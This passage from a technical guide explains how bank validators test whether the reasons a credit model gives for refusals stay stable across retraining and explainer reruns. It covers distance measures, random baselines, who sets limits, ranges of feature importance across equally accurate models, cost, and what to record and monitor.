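The team repeats the comparison for 1,000 applicants whom the current model refuses. At least one of the five retrained models would approve 60 of them. The team reports those separately, because their decision changes as well as their reasons. For the other 940, the average distances are:

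| Refused applicants | Number | Retraining | Rerunning the explainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default risk 8–12% | 440 | 0.36 | 0.12 |
| Default risk above 12% | 500 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| Credit history under two years | 180 | 0.42 | 0.13 |
| Credit history of two years or more | 760 | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| **All** | **940** | **0.27** | **0.09** |

The team needs a random baseline to judge whether 0.27 is large. If it drew four of the 12 features at random for each list, the average distance would be 0.78. This baseline is too lenient, because even a poor explainer usually finds the strongest features. Hwang and colleagues instead make each ranking by slightly shuffling a common order of features. At their middle setting, each pair of features that is reversed from the common order multiplies the ranking's probability by 0.4. With 12 features and four reasons, this gives an average distance of about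 0.33, and their other two settings give about 0.24 and 0.43. Retraining this bank's model therefore changes the reasons about as much as a mild random shuffle would.

Before the test, the bank set limits of 0.15 for rerunning the explainer and 0.30 for retraining the model, and applied them to every group of at least 100 applicants. Rerunning the explainer meets its limit in every group. Retraining meets its limit overall, but not for applicants near the cut-off or those with short histories. In both of these groups, a retrained model typically replaces about one reason in four.

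The two groups overlap, so the team should look at applicants with short histories who are far from the cut-off before deciding which characteristic matters. It should also check accuracy within each group. Sudjianto and Zhang recommend breaking performance down by segment because a model can do well overall but badly for some borrowers. If the five models are not equally accurate for applicants with short histories, some of the change in reasons may come from models that are worse for that group.

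Validators should measure how close each prediction is to the bank's own cut-off. Hwang and colleagues treated predictions between 40 and 60 per cent as uncertain and those below 10 per cent as certain. Under those ranges, an applicant at this bank's 8 per cent cut-off would count as certain, even though a small change in the estimate could reverse the decision.

The next step depends on the validators' authority. *Lessons From Model Risk Management in Financial Institutions for Academic Research* (2024) describes a process in which a rejected model stays out of use until the developers resolve the validators' concerns and submit a revised version for another review. In this case, the developers might group correlated features and repeat the test. They could not drop the unstable fourth reason from the letters, because US lenders may not leave out a principal reason.

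### Who sets the limits

Validators can propose limits but should not set them alone. Compliance staff know what a letter has to contain, and the managers responsible for the model will have to deal with any delay. A model risk committee could weigh these interests and approve the limits before the team trains any models.

No guidance gives a number for how much change in a model's reasons is too much. The main supervisory texts don't call for comparing reasons before and after retraining, so they didn't need one. Sudjianto and Zhang suggest measuring each thing that could go wrong and setting a threshold for acceptable risk, but they don't give one for explanations. Hwang and colleagues caution that exceeding their random baselines does not prove practical harm, and that their four-out-of-five rule is only illustrative.

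A single limit would also be hard to apply across banks, because the same change produces different distances in letters of different lengths. Replacing one reason gives a distance of 0.4 if the letter lists four reasons, 0.5 if it lists three and 0.67 if it lists two. A limit of 0.45 would therefore allow one replacement in a four-reason letter but not in a three-reason letter.

Limits are easier to defend when they describe something that matters to the applicant. A bank could require the leading reason to stay the same in 90 per cent of pairs, and allow a feature to reverse direction for no more than 1 per cent of applicants. Those percentages are still judgements, but managers and examiners can debate them without having to understand technical measures such as Jaccard distance.

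### Reporting a range instead of one ranking

Validation reports often need to describe the whole model as well as individual decisions. If equally accurate models rank the features differently, the report can give a range for each feature's importance. Fisher and colleagues start with one model's reliance on a feature:

$$MR(f)=\frac{\text{error of } f \text{ with the feature scrambled}}{\text{ordinary error of } f}$$

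Scrambling a feature means giving each borrower someone else's value for it. A result of 1 means the model doesn't rely on the feature, and a result of 2 means scrambling the feature doubles the model's error. **Model class reliance** is the range from the lowest to the highest result in the Rashomon set.

In the earlier two-feature example, suppose the best model has a mean squared error of 0.5, and the tolerance is 0.00625, just enough to include models A and B. The best model's reliance on card utilisation is about 1.5. Across all models within the tolerance, that reliance ranges from about 1.04, near model B, to 2.4, near model A. Reliance on card balance has the same range. A report based only on the best model would not show that an accurate model can almost ignore either feature.

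Fisher and colleagues' definition also works for groups of features. Scrambling utilisation and balance together gives a range of about 2.7 to 3.1. Every accurate model therefore relies heavily on the pair, and only the division of importance between the two is uncertain. This result is much more useful to a validator than either single ranking.

If the top of a feature's range is close to 1, the bank could drop the feature with little loss of accuracy. If the bottom is well above 1, every accurate model of that kind relies on it.

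The range of a feature's importance across good models can change with the data. Donnelly, Rudin and colleagues (2023), in *The Rashomon Importance Distribution*, drew 500 bootstrap samples from an artificial dataset of 124 records and found every good decision tree for each sample. The number of good trees varied from ten to more than ten thousand. In one sample, the importance of one feature ranged from −0.1 to 0.33, where 0 means no importance, which suggests that a model can be good without relying on that feature. In another sample, the range was 0.33 to 0.36, which suggests that every good model needs it.

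Their solution is to average over the samples. For feature $j$ and any level of importance $k$, they calculate

$$\widehat{RID}_j(k)=\frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\frac{\text{good models for sample } b \text{ with importance at most } k}{\text{all good models for sample } b}$$

where $B$ is the number of bootstrap samples. Suppose three samples have 10, 200 and 10,000 good models, and the shares with importance of at most 0.1 are 20, 50 and 80 per cent. The result is the plain average, 50 per cent. Pooling all the models would give 79 per cent, because the third sample would swamp the others. From the full distribution, a validator can report a typical importance and a range around it, or the probability that a feature matters at all.

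In simulations where the researchers knew the true process, their ranges contained the true importance about 95 per cent of the time. Each alternative they compared in these simulations almost always missed it for at least one feature. However, the method needs many samples. It takes 738 samples to keep the estimate within 0.05 of its target with 95 per cent confidence.

A bank with boosted trees can't apply either method exactly. When Donnelly and colleagues published, software could find the full Rashomon set only for decision trees, linear models and generalised linear models such as logistic regression. Fisher and colleagues described the calculation for neural networks as an open problem. The bank could instead analyse a scorecard it keeps as a benchmark, or report each variable's lowest and highest importance across its own retrained models. That range is a minimum, since training more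 models can only widen it.

These ranges describe importance across all borrowers. For a single applicant, Hwang and colleagues suggest a short table with each feature's median attribution, the range of its attributions and ranks, and how often it ranked in the top three. In five runs for Alice, the rejected German Credit applicant, savings ranked from first to fourth, and existing credit lines ranked from second to eleventh.

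### Cost and limits

Computing the explanations is usually the slowest part. Hwang and colleagues needed about 24 hours on one high-end graphics processor to explain 9,000 applicants once with Kernel SHAP. The worked example explains each applicant ten times, once for each of five models and five more times for the explainer reruns. At the same speed, 940 applicants would take about 25 hours in total. Versions of SHAP built for tree-based models can be much faster. The LIME test took 10 to 12 seconds per applicant on a laptop, or roughly three hours for 1,000 applicants.

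A validator who compares only a handful of models can easily miss a problem. If one training run in ten gives an applicant a different leading reason, there is a 59 per cent chance that it won't show up in five runs. More runs would help, but changing only the seed or the sample still covers a small part of the Rashomon set. Brunet and colleagues found more disagreement when they also varied the type of model and its settings. A good result therefore applies to the bank's current training procedure, not to every accurate model the bank could have built.

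Stable explanations can also be wrong. Hwang and colleagues got steadier explanations from cluster centres, but on Give Me Some Credit between 78 and 90 per cent of them had a different top three from the one computed with the full training data. For a decision tree, 89 per cent differed, compared with 6 per cent for ordinary random samples. The LIME study also warns that consistent explanations may describe the model poorly. A validator therefore needs to test faithfulness separately, and for a scorecard can do so by comparing the explanation with the points.

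### What to record

Sudjianto and Zhang advise banks to match the depth of validation to a model's risk, and to document changes, the reasons for them and the evidence that the model still meets its standards. For a model that decides credit applications, the validation report should record:

- what the bank uses the explanations for, and how many reasons it gives
- the accuracy tolerance and the limits on change, with who approved them and when
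- the data, settings and seeds for every model, including those the team dropped
- the explainer's version and settings, and the background records themselves
- each model's accuracy, overall and by group
- the distances for retraining and for rerunning the explainer, with the random baseline and the results by group
- how often each reason appeared, and any feature that reversed direction
- the number of applicants whose decision changed
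- what the test didn't cover, such as other types of model or a later period of lending
- the finding, the response and the date of the next test.

The monitoring plan can use the test results as a baseline. Suppose the bank in the example retrains on a new year of accounts and the average distance between the old and new reasons is 0.45. Resampling the old data produced only 0.27, so borrowers' behaviour may have changed. Sudjianto and Zhang describe a check in which the team matches each new borrower with similar borrowers in the earlier test data and compares the old model's errors on the two groups. If the errors differ, the relationship between the features and default has probably changed, and new reasons may be justified. If they don't, the team should look for another cause, such as a change in how the bank prepares its data.

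The plan should specify:

- how often the team repeats the full test, and which events require it sooner, such as new features, new settings or a new explainer
- a fixed set of past applications to explain with the old and new models at every retraining
- the amount of change that triggers a review, and who can delay the new model
- limits on shifts in the most important features, such as a sudden rise in card use
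- how long the bank keeps each old model, its background records and the reasons it gave.
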